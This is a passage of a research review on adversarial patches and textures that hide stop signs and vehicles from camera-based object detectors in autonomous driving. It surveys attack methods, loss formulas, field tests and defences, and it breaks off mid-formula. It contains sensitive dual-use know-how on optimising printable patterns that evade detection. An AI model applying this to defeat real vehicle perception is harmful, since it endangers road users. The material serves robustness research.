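# Robust detection of stop signs and vehicles under adversarial texture attacks in autonomous driving

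## How a camera detector finds signs and cars, and how a changed surface can hide them

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use cameras to find the things they must stop for or steer around, such as traffic signs, other vehicles and people. They do this with an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a class ("stop sign", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers train the network on many thousands of labelled photographs instead of writing rules for what a stop sign looks like. The network comes to rely on whatever colours, edges and textures occurred with the correct labels in those photographs.

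An attacker can exploit a detector's reliance on learned cues by computing a pattern that disturbs them and putting it on a real object as a sticker, a poster or paint. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, while an appearing attack makes it report one that isn't there. The first hiding attacks on stop signs, in the late 2010s, used printed stickers and posters, and later ones covered whole vehicles. Researchers have since proposed many defences but tested a good number of them only on stored images. It is much less clear how well these defences work with a printed pattern, a moving camera and a car that has to brake.

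### From image to box

Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced the YOLO family of detectors, which remains the usual target in this field. Their first version shrinks the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell proposes two boxes, so a single pass through the network yields 98 candidates, most of them worthless. Every candidate carries a position, a size and a score. In the notation of Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, a study of a randomised defence for driving, the final score is

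$$\text{confidence} = o \cdot \max_c p_c ,$$

where $o$ is the "objectness" (how strongly the network indicates that the box holds any object at all) and $p_c$ is the score for class $c$.

The detector then filters the candidates in two steps. It first deletes every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. Next it removes duplicates, since several candidates usually land on the same object. The usual procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other that overlaps it too much. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, if two boxes measure 40 by 40 pixels and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. Wu and colleagues use common settings, a confidence threshold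 of 0.3 and an IoU limit of 0.4, so their detector would delete the lower-scoring of these two boxes.

YOLO is a one-stage detector, which places and classifies boxes in the same pass. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the main two-stage design. Its first network slides over the image, tries nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each position, and scores each box on how likely it is to contain an object of any kind. A second network classifies and refines the best few hundred. Two-stage detectors have tended to be more accurate but slower. An attacker can hide an object from them at either stage, because a region that scores too low in the first stage never reaches the classifier.

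*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of YOLO that learns to output one box per object, so it doesn't need a separate step to remove duplicates. Most convolutional detectors still need that step. Dropping it gives no obvious protection against hiding attacks, because they target the confidence score, which newer designs still use.

### What a tracker adds

A car normally acts on detections from more than one frame. A tracker links these detections into a path for each object, usually with a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object will appear next and corrects the prediction with the new detection. The tracker matches new boxes to predicted ones by their overlap.

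The tracker uses two rules to decide which objects the rest of the car's software treats as present. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that, with a camera running at 30 frames per second, a tracker typically opens a track after about 6 frames of steady detection and deletes it after about 60 frames without a match. To erase a stop sign that already has a track, an attack that only hides the sign from the detector must therefore succeed for about two seconds without a break. Jia and colleagues conclude that this requires a success rate above 98% per frame. Even at 98%, if misses were independent from frame to frame, the detector would miss the sign in all 60 frames only about 30% of the time. But Wu and colleagues found that misses cluster at the distances where the pattern works, which makes long runs more likely than this calculation suggests.

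The rule for opening tracks can favour the attacker. If a pattern halves the detection rate from the moment the sign comes into view, the detector has a one in 64 chance of finding the sign in every frame of a given six-frame stretch (again assuming independence), and the tracker may never register it. Jia and colleagues also showed that an attacker can erase the true box and substitute one shifted slightly to the side, so that the track drifts away from the object. On recorded driving video, attacking three consecutive frames was nearly always enough.

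### Computing a pattern that hides an object

Wu and colleagues write the attacked image as

$$X_{adv} = M \odot A(P) + (1 - M) \odot X .$$

Here $X$ is the original image and $P$ is the computed pattern. $A$ is a transformation that scales, rotates and places the pattern as the camera would record it. The mask $M$ equals 1 at pixels the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The resulting image shows the transformed pattern inside the mask and the original image outside it.

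The attacker then looks for the $P$ that minimises a loss,

$$L_{hide} = \alpha \, L_{conf} + L_{colours} .$$

The first term falls as the detector's confidence in the object falls. The second penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce or that would look conspicuous, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. To find the pattern, the attacker uses gradients to calculate how a slight change in each pixel would alter the loss, shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Attackers usually apply the loss to the candidate boxes before the detector removes duplicates, partly because that step does not yield useful gradients. They also have to suppress every good candidate on the object, because one remaining box is enough for a detection.

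Suppose a detector gives a clean stop sign an objectness of 0.86 and a class score of 0.95, which multiply to a confidence of 0.82. A patch lowers the objectness to 0.26 but the class score only to 0.93, so the confidence falls to 0.24. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector discards the box, and the sign is missing from the output even though "stop sign" is still by far the most likely class at that spot.

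Lowering the threshold to 0.2 brings the sign back, but it also brings back every other detection that scores between 0.2 and 0.3. These might include a red shop sign at 0.27 and a tail lamp at 0.22, both mistaken for stop signs. A car with this setting would make such errors on every ordinary drive, though it may never meet an attack. Wu and colleagues identify this as a basic obstacle for defences, because attacked objects and harmless false detections both tend to have low scores, and the score alone cannot separate them.

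An object's track from earlier frames can sometimes supply the missing evidence. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same dilemma for people whose scores drop from 0.8 to 0.4 and then 0.1 as they walk behind obstacles. Its tracker matches high-scoring boxes first, then accepts a low-scoring box only if it overlaps the predicted position of an existing track. It holds lost tracks for 30 frames. Under this rule, the sign at 0.24 would be kept if the tracker was already following it, and the shop sign at 0.27 would be rejected. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for occlusion and did not test it against attacks, and it cannot help with a sign that never got a track.

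### Making the pattern survive a change of view

A pattern computed for one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with expectation over transformation: optimise the pattern for its average effect over many random viewing conditions. Applied to a hiding attack, it reads

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim T}\left[ L_{hide}\big(M_A \odot A(P) + (1 - M_A) \odot X\big) \right],$$

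where $T$ is a distribution of distances, angles and lighting that the attacker chooses, and the mask $M_A$ moves with the pattern. At each step the attacker draws a batch of random views, averages the gradients and updates the pattern. The transformation can be a full 3D rendering of an object with the pattern on its surface, which is how attackers compute camouflage for cars. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle this way, and an image classifier (a network that gives one label to the whole picture) labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints.

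Covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the surface. The pattern's success also depends on how well the attacker guesses $T$, and it can fail at distances or in light that the optimisation rarely sampled. Attacks on the same sign use different choices of $T$. Wu and colleagues note that one early attack draws sign sizes uniformly, while a later one takes them from real driving traces.

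### Pixel noise, patches and whole-surface textures

Much of the theory of adversarial examples concerns tiny changes to every pixel. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the usual condition, which for this case is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, meaning that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. A typical limit is 4/255, or four steps on a 256-level brightness scale, which people hardly notice. Because the change covers the sky and the road as well as the sign, an attacker would have to alter the digital image inside the car. Such changes matter here mainly because they were the first used in adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on attacked examples.

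An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a stop sign, covers only one region of an object, but its colours can be almost anything. An adversarial texture covers most or all of the object's surface, and on a vehicle it is also called camouflage.

The difference in area affects how much evidence a defence can use. A sticker on a stop sign leaves much of the red face, the white border and perhaps some of the lettering unchanged, so a defence that finds the sticker and blanks it out leaves the detector a damaged but genuine sign. Blanking out a texture that covers a car removes the car's body too. The detector is left with evidence that paint does not control, such as the outline, the wheels and windows, the shadow on the road, the car's place in a lane, and its motion. Detectors do use some of this evidence. Redmon and colleagues point out, for example, that YOLO processes the whole image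 and so picks up context along with appearance. But the body surface is normally a large part of the evidence, and a defence against camouflage has to work without it.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared patch and texture attacks on images of people. An undefended Faster R-CNN scored 96.2 on clean images and 37.3 under a patch attack (on the AP50 scale explained below, where 100 is perfect). Under two textures printed across clothing, its score fell from 86.4 to 0.2 and 0.3. Ten defences designed for patches scored between 0 and 6 on the textures. One of them, Jedi, which finds patches by their unusually high entropy, raised the patch score to 64.4 but scored only 2.3 and 0.7 on the textures. The people were rendered, and the patch and texture figures come from different image sets, so the exact numbers should not be applied to cars. A car body is also rigid and has parts that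 a painter would leave alone. Still, the textures lowered detection more than the patch did, as the argument from untouched evidence would predict.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights, and computes gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on one model and uses it on another that they cannot inspect. Transfer is the more realistic case for a production car whose software is secret. White-box tests are more demanding because they measure how the system holds up against the worst pattern anyone has found.

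An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as their knowledge of the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who exploits that specification. If a pattern is optimised against an undefended YOLO and then tested on a defended one, the attack is white-box with respect to YOLO but only a transfer attack on the defended system, so the result tends to overstate how well the defence works.

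Even an evaluation that its designers call adaptive can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of each of thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests. Those defences protected classifiers, but the techniques also apply to detectors. If a cleaning step blocks the gradients, the attacker runs the real step on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. If the defence is random, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws, which is expectation over transformation applied to the defence instead of the view. The fairest test of a random defence therefore gives the attacker everything except the random numbers in use at that moment, and Wu and colleagues adopt this rule.

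### How studies count success

Attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the attack achieves its aim, and studies differ on the aim. Wu and colleagues count a frame as a success if the detector misses the object, gives it the wrong class or places the box badly. Others count only misses. The choice of frames can matter even more, because the detector may miss the clean object in many of them, so a success rate means little without the clean miss rate. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports a 71.2% success rate for a sticker attack on YOLOv2, an old detector, using printed stop signs filmed from 45 metres down to 4. That figure is the average miss rate over nine distance bands. But YOLOv2 found no clean sign beyond 20 metres, and the same average for the clean sign comes to 66.4%. Nearly all of the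 apparent success came from YOLOv2's failure to detect distant signs even without the sticker.

Average precision does not depend on a single confidence threshold. The evaluator ranks all boxes by confidence, lowers the threshold step by step, and records precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found) at each step. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. For AP50, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, and mAP50 is the mean AP50 over all classes. Many papers also report an average over stricter IoU thresholds, up to 0.95, which is lower. On the same images, the undefended YOLO of Wu and colleagues scores 0.562 on mAP50 and 0.371 on the stricter average.

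AP50 and attack success rate can give different pictures of the same attack. If the stop sign at 0.24 still outranks every false stop sign in the test set, AP50 does not fall, but a car with a confidence threshold of 0.3 misses the sign. A defence can also lower the success rate simply by accepting lower-confidence boxes, and any resulting increase in false detections will show up only in precision or AP50. A study that reports only one of the two measures can therefore misjudge an attack or a defence.

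Both measures evaluate only the detector's output. System-level success means that the attack changes what the vehicle does or displays. Wang and colleagues measure it as the share of runs in which the car passes the stop line. Measuring it properly requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle steers or brakes in response to detections, changing the next camera image. If the car brakes early, its camera captures more frames of the sign from a distance than if it keeps going and soon passes the sign.

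## Field tests of printed stop signs

Early tests of printed adversarial images used classifiers and a camera held at one short distance. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) asked whether such images would also fool a detector in a car, whose distance from the sign keeps changing. They photographed stop signs from a car window, cropped the signs from 100 of the pictures, and altered them with three standard methods to fool a YOLO detector. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which correspond to a few metres on the road because a real sign is much larger.

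At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints and only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%. This smaller gap is weak evidence that the alterations work less well at the longer distance, since YOLO also missed most of the unaltered prints there. But a fairer measure also suggests that they do. Among signs that YOLO found without the pattern and missed with it in the digital files, the share it found again in photographs of the prints rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

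The team then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, running YOLO on images from a windscreen camera at two frames per second. In one run, YOLO labelled an altered sign a sports ball for two frames. Otherwise it performed similarly on altered and unaltered prints, and Lu and colleagues concluded that a majority vote over frames would protect a car. They conceded that their attack was weak because it lowered YOLO's entire output, including box coordinates, instead of concentrating on the stop-sign score. They had also computed each pattern for a single photograph, without accounting for changes of view.

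Other researchers objected within days. Quartz, in *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, quoted Ian Goodfellow of Google, an early researcher on adversarial examples, as saying that the patterns "do clearly interfere" with the detector. The results at 0.5 metres support him. Five days after the paper appeared, Athalye (2017) responded in *Robust adversarial inputs* with an altered picture of a cat. An ordinary adversarial version stopped fooling the network when he enlarged it by 0.2%, but a version optimised over random scales and rotations kept fooling it. The network was a classifier, so the experiment did not settle the question for detectors.

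### Road signs that fooled classifiers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to road signs with Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). They searched for a pattern that would make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, averaging the loss over real photographs taken from many positions and over simulated changes in view and brightness. They printed some patterns as full-size posters and others as black and white stickers to put on a real sign.

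The team photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees off-centre. A small classifier trained on 17 types of American sign classified the poster as a speed limit sign from all 15 positions. One set of stickers also worked from all 15. Another set, shaped like graffiti, worked from 10 and failed only at 5 or 10 feet. For the road test, the team filmed from a car that started about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove at up to 20 mph. The poster worked in every sampled frame, and stickers worked in 84.8%. Stickers computed for a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, worked in 87.5% of frames. Both classifiers' task was much easier than that of a car's detector, because a person had cropped the sign out of every frame by hand.

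In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) focused on the cropping and ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 team's own photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu's team gave no detection rates for the videos because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test. They concluded that there was "currently no evidence" of a pattern that could fool a detector across ordinary changes of view.

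### Why the same sign can fool a classifier and not a detector

Both teams could be right about their own experiments. The RP2 classifiers received a cropped sign resized to 32 by 32 pixels, so at every distance the sign filled the image and the pattern fell on nearly the same pixels.

A detector receives the whole scene, and the sign takes up more of it as the car approaches. Suppose a stop sign 76 centimetres wide is 150 pixels wide in the image at 5 metres. At 25 metres it is 30 pixels wide, and a printed detail 2 centimetres across shrinks from about four pixels to less than one. The detector may respond quite differently to the two images, so an attacker has to optimise the pattern for the whole range of sizes.

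The attack also has to work across many boxes at once. YOLOv2, the version the RP2 team later attacked, proposes five boxes in each of 19 by 19 cells, 1,805 in all, and the sign moves from cell to cell as the car approaches. Boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so the pattern appears at a slightly different place and scale in each. Lu and colleagues argued that this variation would tend to disrupt the pattern, and that a detector could also use the sign's surroundings.

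Later attacks supported much of this reasoning. The RP2 team's first patterns against detectors failed whenever the sign moved from its original position in the image. Another team's stickers hid an outdoor sign from YOLOv3 in 76.6% of frames when the sign had no pole and in 53% when it stood on one.

Still, the second paper by Lu and colleagues did not isolate the difference between classifiers and detectors. The RP2 patterns were made using small road-sign classifiers and targeted a speed limit class that the standard detectors did not have. Testing them on YOLO was therefore also a transfer attack on an unrelated network, which might have failed even if that network had been a classifier. Careful cropping also does not fully explain the success of RP2. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the stickered signs loosely and at random, their two classifiers still misclassified 90% and 100% of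 the images, although they output the intended speed limit less often (70% and 60%).

### Patterns computed for detectors

By December 2017, three of the four sceptics had built a working attack. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised a pattern covering the whole face of a sign to lower Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score, averaged over frames from 12 filmed approaches. They printed three patterns, stuck them to a real sign and filmed them from a passing car. All three had worked when pasted digitally into video, but in print only the most extreme one worked with any regularity.

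The altered sign's effect depended heavily on the background. Against trees, Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and a clean sign in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it detected the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and the clean one in 80 of 128. At close range against the sky, it detected the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames, so a car would have detected the sign late. The clean sign was a third narrower than the altered one, which probably reduced how often it was detected at a distance. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed even in digital tests.

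The RP2 team had more success with small stickers. In the same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) presented a short video in which two stickers kept YOLOv2 from detecting a stop sign until the camera was close. A blog post by members of the team, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), gave that distance as 3 to 4 feet (about a metre).

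*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) adapted the RP2 attack to object detectors. At each step, the attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability that the detector assigns to any box in any grid cell, while the sign's position and rotation vary at random. A smoothness penalty replaced RP2's limit on the size of the change, because pixelated patterns lost their effect at a distance. The team printed a full-size poster and a pair of rectangular stickers, then filmed each while moving toward the sign from 30 feet (9 metres) away until it left the frame. Outdoors, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. Indoors, it missed the sign in about 85% of frames with either one.

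The paper does not break these rates down by distance or angle, and the whole outdoor test took place at very short range. Wang and colleagues give the braking distance at 30 mph as about 15 metres, so a car at that speed would have needed to start braking before the video began.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) filmed from much further away. They attacked Faster R-CNN, whose first stage may propose many overlapping regions around one sign. They used expectation over transformation to push the label in all these regions towards another class, such as "person" or "sports ball", while varying the sign's size, position, rotation and background. They altered only the red area, so that people could still read the word STOP.

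Chen and colleagues printed whole adversarial stop signs and photographed them indoors from the 15 positions used in the RP2 tests. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's top answer was not "stop sign". The strong versions aimed at "person" and "sports ball" each succeeded from 14 positions, and a third strong version with no target class succeeded from 11. The less conspicuous versions succeeded from only 2, 8 and 8 positions. The detector recognised all three strong signs at 60 degrees, which Chen and colleagues attribute to leaving oblique views out of the optimisation.

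In the road test, each strong sign stood beside a real one in a parking lot while a car drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 metres) at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. It found the printed signs in one of 1,217 frames over three drives. This is the most convincing result of the early tests, because the real sign rules out distance, light and camera quality as explanations for the misses.

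Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) returned to stickers in *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB), using an ordinary office printer and covering 20 to 25% of a real sign. They attacked YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN and added two things to the usual method: simulated views that placed the sign in plausible street scenes, and a loss term that rewarded changes in the network's intermediate layers as well as in its final scores. With YOLOv3 and a head-on camera 5 to 25 metres away, the realistic scenes raised the success rate from 31% to 53%, and the intermediate-layer term raised it to 60%.

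The attack's average success rate rose with distance, from 70% at 10 to 15 metres to 89% at 20 to 25 metres, partly because YOLOv3 has difficulty with small signs of any kind. The rate also rose with viewing angle, from 60% head-on to 83% at 60 degrees, even though YOLOv3 recognised clean signs nearly as well at wide angles as head-on. Unlike Chen's team, Zhao and colleagues had included oblique views in their optimisation, which probably explains why their stickers worked at an angle where the ShapeShifter signs failed.

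They also filmed from a car that started 25 metres away. The stickers succeeded in 75% of frames at 6 km/h and 72% at 30 km/h on a straight road, and in 64% and 60% when the car turned left at a crossroads, so speed seemed to make little difference. An appearing attack with a poster succeeded in 63% to 81% of frames and worked best at close range. These rates are all well below the 98% per frame that Jia and colleagues calculated an attack would need to erase a sign that a tracker already follows. But the stickers worked best at long range, where a track would normally begin, so they might have delayed the first track without erasing an existing one.

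### Transfer to other detectors

Two of the teams ran other detectors on their videos to test whether the attacks transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which the hiding attack succeeded.

| Pattern | Tested on | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 poster (Eykholt and colleagues) | YOLOv2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| The same poster | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| YOLOv2 stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | YOLOv2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
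| The same stickers | Faster R-CNN | 58.9% | 18.9% |
| YOLOv3 stickers (Zhao and colleagues) | Four other detectors | 21–72% | 9–46% |
| Faster R-CNN stickers (Zhao and colleagues) | Four other detectors | 86–99% | 58–78% |

In every case, the attacks transferred less well to other detectors outdoors than indoors. For the YOLOv2 patterns, transfer weakened far more than the white-box attack did. Indoor results are therefore a poor guide to how well a pattern will transfer on a road. The high rates in the last row may also include signs that the other detectors would have missed without stickers. One of the four, SSD, could not detect a clean stop sign beyond 15 metres, so Zhao and colleagues shortened its video.

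Chen and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a transfer as failed if the other model detected a stop sign anywhere in the picture with at least 30% confidence. Of seven other detectors, six found the untargeted sign in all 15 indoor photographs and the seventh found it in 12. Results for the "person" version varied more, with one detector finding a stop sign in only one photograph and another finding one in all 15. The untargeted pattern had hidden the sign from its target model in every frame of a parking-lot drive but almost never worked against other models, so success against the target model is a poor guide to transfer.

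### From filmed frames to a car that must stop

These experiments showed that a printed pattern can hide a stop sign from the detector it was computed for, even when a camera records the sign from changing viewpoints. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen on the road. The drives took place in a parking lot, on a straight road and at a crossroads, mostly in good light. Several hundred frames from one approach to a sign also share the same print, camera, background and weather, so statistically they are closer to one trial than to several hundred.

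Attempts to repeat the tests show that a success rate for a printed sign means little without details of the print, the camera path and the detector. Wang and colleagues copied the outdoor approach used for the YOLOv2 attack and measured 61.0% success, close to the original 63.5%. But when they filmed from the line a car would drive, with the sign at the roadside, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. They also printed sign images supplied by the SIB team, and YOLOv3 detected those in at least 90% of frames at every distance from 4 to 20 metres. However, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced SIB with a success rate of 84.5%, against 60.5% in the original.

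None of the early tests used detections to control a car's brakes. They targeted general-purpose networks trained on 80 everyday classes, such as people, dogs and sports balls, and Chen and colleagues doubted that a safety-critical system would use such a network unchanged. The attacks looked much weaker when later studies tested them on complete driving systems. None of the attacks that Wang and colleagues first tested made a simulated car run a stop sign, and only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle worked on production cars.

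Printed signs still work against newer equipment, however. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test vehicle that approached a ShapeShifter sign from 50 metres, with its networks running on an onboard processor. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, distances at which a car at city speed would need to begin braking. A second network, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, still found the sign at both distances. The attacker optimised the pattern against the detector alone, so the test does not show how well the second network would perform against a pattern aimed at both.

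## Rendered and scale-model tests of camouflaged vehicles

Unlike a stop sign, which is flat and faces oncoming traffic, a car has curved panels, and other drivers see it from behind, the side and every angle in between. A patch on a door drops out of view once the camera moves behind the car. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) write in *FCA* that patches on cars also tend to fail at long range and when something blocks part of the car. Glossy paint reflects the sky and the street, which can wash out a pattern.

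Most attackers cover the car's whole body with an adversarial texture, usually leaving the windows and tyres alone. Repainting a real car thousands of times to find a pattern is impractical, so they search on a 3D model. They nearly always use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. Some then print the result and stick it on a toy or scale model.

### Optimising paint on a 3D model

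A 3D car model consists of a mesh of small facets, which fixes the shape, and a texture, the flat image that colours them. A UV map records which point of the texture belongs on which point of the mesh, much as a sewing pattern does for cloth. Given the mesh $M$, the texture $T$ and a camera position $\theta$, a renderer $R$ produces the picture that the camera would take. The FCA team paste this picture into a street scene from CARLA:

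$$X_{adv} = m \odot R(M, T; \theta) + (1 - m) \odot X .$$

This is the formula for a patch on a stop sign, with a renderer in place of the transformation. The mask $m$ now marks an ordinary car already in the scene $X$. The renderer uses the same camera position as the scene, so the painted car is drawn over the ordinary one.

As with a patch, the attacker follows the gradient of the loss $L$, which now has to pass through the renderer. By the chain rule,

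$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial X_{adv}} \cdot m \cdot \frac{\partial R}{\partial T} .$$

In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute $\partial L / \partial X_{adv}$ from the detector. The term $\partial R / \partial T$ is harder to obtain, because a game engine outputs an image but no information about how different paint would have changed it. Much of the research on vehicle camouflage has sought a good substitute for this term.

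### Working without the simulator's gradients

CAMOU, which Yang Zhang and colleagues presented in 2019, trained a second neural network to imitate the simulator and detector together by predicting a detection score from a pattern. The attacker alternates between using this network's gradients to improve the pattern and retraining the network on actual scores from the simulator and detector.

Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, tried to rebuild CAMOU without its code but could not get it to work. Their stand-in for the detector was accurate only for a narrow range of colours, so after a few steps the pattern fooled the stand-in but not the detector.

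The attack searches by trial and error instead of using gradients. It starts from 100 random mosaics, renders a car in each one from 16 camera positions, and keeps the mosaics that lower the average detection score most. It then changes these at random and, when a change lowers the score, moves further in the same direction. The best setting uses a 16 by 16 grid of coloured squares, repeated four times each way across the texture so that some of the pattern is visible from any side.

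The target, a two-stage detector called Light-Head R-CNN, found an ordinary black car in 91% of the test images, a car with a random mosaic in 57%, and a car with the best optimised mosaic in 39%. About two thirds of the effect therefore came from covering the car in bright squares of any kind. When the team blurred random colours into one another, which looks more like normal paint, the detector found the car in 88% of images. A study of vehicle camouflage needs a randomly painted car for comparison as well as an ordinary one, to separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of bright paint.

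### Renderers that pass gradients back

FCA used a neural renderer to approximate $\partial R / \partial T$, which allowed it to optimise the texture of the entire body directly instead of repeating one tile. It computed the camouflage against YOLOv3 on 12,500 CARLA images and tested it on four other detectors. The share of cars these detectors found fell from 82–92% to 29–34%.

The camouflage was less reliable at medium range. In another test with rendered cars on a plain background, it hid the car from YOLOv5 in nearly every image at 1.5 and 3 metres, but in only 69% to 92% of images at 10 metres, depending on the viewing direction. These rates include only cars that YOLOv5 detected without the camouflage.

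The team also printed the camouflage on an office laser printer, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs from eight directions. Mask R-CNN detected the plain car in 97% of the photographs and the camouflaged car in 29%. For YOLOv5, the rates were 100% and 65%.

FCA's renderer has its own simple light source, so the painted car shows none of the shadows and reflections of the street around it. The Differentiable Transformation Attack (DTA, 2022) addressed this with a network that learns from CARLA how the surroundings change a car's colours. The same group simplified the network a year later. As Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, describe it, the new version takes a picture of a grey car and outputs two maps, $a$ and $b$. A paint colour $c$ then appears in the image as

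$$x = a \odot c + b .$$

Suppose two neighbouring squares of a pattern have brightness 50 and 200 on the 256-level scale. In shade, $a$ might be 0.4 and $b$ 10, so the camera records the squares as 30 and 90. Under glare, $a$ might be 0.2 and $b$ 190, so it records them as 200 and 230. Glare has reduced their contrast from 150 to 30, which may be too little to disturb a detector. An attacker whose renderer includes this effect can search for patterns that remain effective despite it.

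DTA projected a flat pattern onto the car in a simple way that distorted it on curved panels. ACTIVE projects the pattern along three axes and, at each point of the body, uses the axis that the surface faces most directly. It computes the surface's direction from a depth image and doesn't need a UV map, so one pattern fits many vehicles. Suryanto and colleagues optimised the pattern on five car models at once.

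ACTIVE also changed the aim of the attack. FCA lowers the score for "car", which may leave a box labeled "truck" in the same place, and a self-driving car would presumably still avoid hitting a truck. ACTIVE lowers the scores for every class so that no box remains.

### The renderer gap

Suryanto and colleagues then tested whether camouflages still work when moved from the renderer used to create them to Unreal Engine 4, which models light and materials in much more detail. With FCA's camouflage, YOLOv3's AP50 for the car was 52.1 in FCA's own renderer and 92.3 in Unreal Engine, close to the 99.6 for an unpainted car. With DTA's camouflage, AP50 rose from 16.9 to 42.0, and with ACTIVE's it rose from 1.3 to 7.3.

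Reflections seem to have been the main cause, as they covered much of FCA's pattern on the metallic body. FCA's renderer could not produce such reflections, so the optimisation did not account for them.

A wider test, with more varied camera positions, included painted controls. YOLOv3 scored 90.7 on the ordinary car, 70.0 on a random pattern and 76.9 on FCA, so FCA lowered the score less than the random pattern did. CAMOU (59.2) and the mosaic from trial-and-error search (58.0) did little better than a simple, unoptimised camouflage print (60.3). Only DTA (33.3) and ACTIVE (19.5) clearly beat the controls. Suryanto's team designed both, and tested all the attacks in the simulator for which they had built their own renderers, so the test favoured their attacks. They re-optimised CAMOU and the mosaic for the same simulator, car and detector, but used FCA's published texture unchanged.

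FCA's failure in Unreal Engine is hard to reconcile with its success on a toy car. Surface finish may explain part of the difference, because printed paper reflects much less than metallic paint. If so, an attacker could recover some of FCA's effect by using matt vinyl, and a detector that withstood FCA on shiny simulated cars would have done so partly because of the shine.

ACTIVE also transferred to networks it was not optimised against, though unevenly. On cars and streets not used in the optimisation, it lowered YOLOv7's AP50 from 92.5 to 41.6, while a random pattern lowered it by only 7 points. The AP50 of Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, fell from 83.8 to 14.7, but a random pattern alone lowered it to 47.8.

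The camouflage also fooled segmentation networks, which label each pixel. One network, trained on street scenes, correctly labelled 90.7% of an ordinary car's pixels but only 17.5% of a camouflaged car's. In the stop-sign drive, a ShapeShifter print fooled the object detector, but a segmentation network still found the sign. A texture over a whole car leaves much less of the original surface for a segmentation network to use.

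### RAUCA in simulation and on model cars

All of these attacks paid little attention to weather. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, rendered their training images in 16 conditions, combining four heights of the sun with four densities of fog. They also combined FCA's exact UV map with a network like DTA's that adds light and shadow. The attack loss is

$$L_{atk} = -\log\left(1 - \max_b \; \mathrm{IoU}_b \cdot o_b \cdot p_b\right),$$

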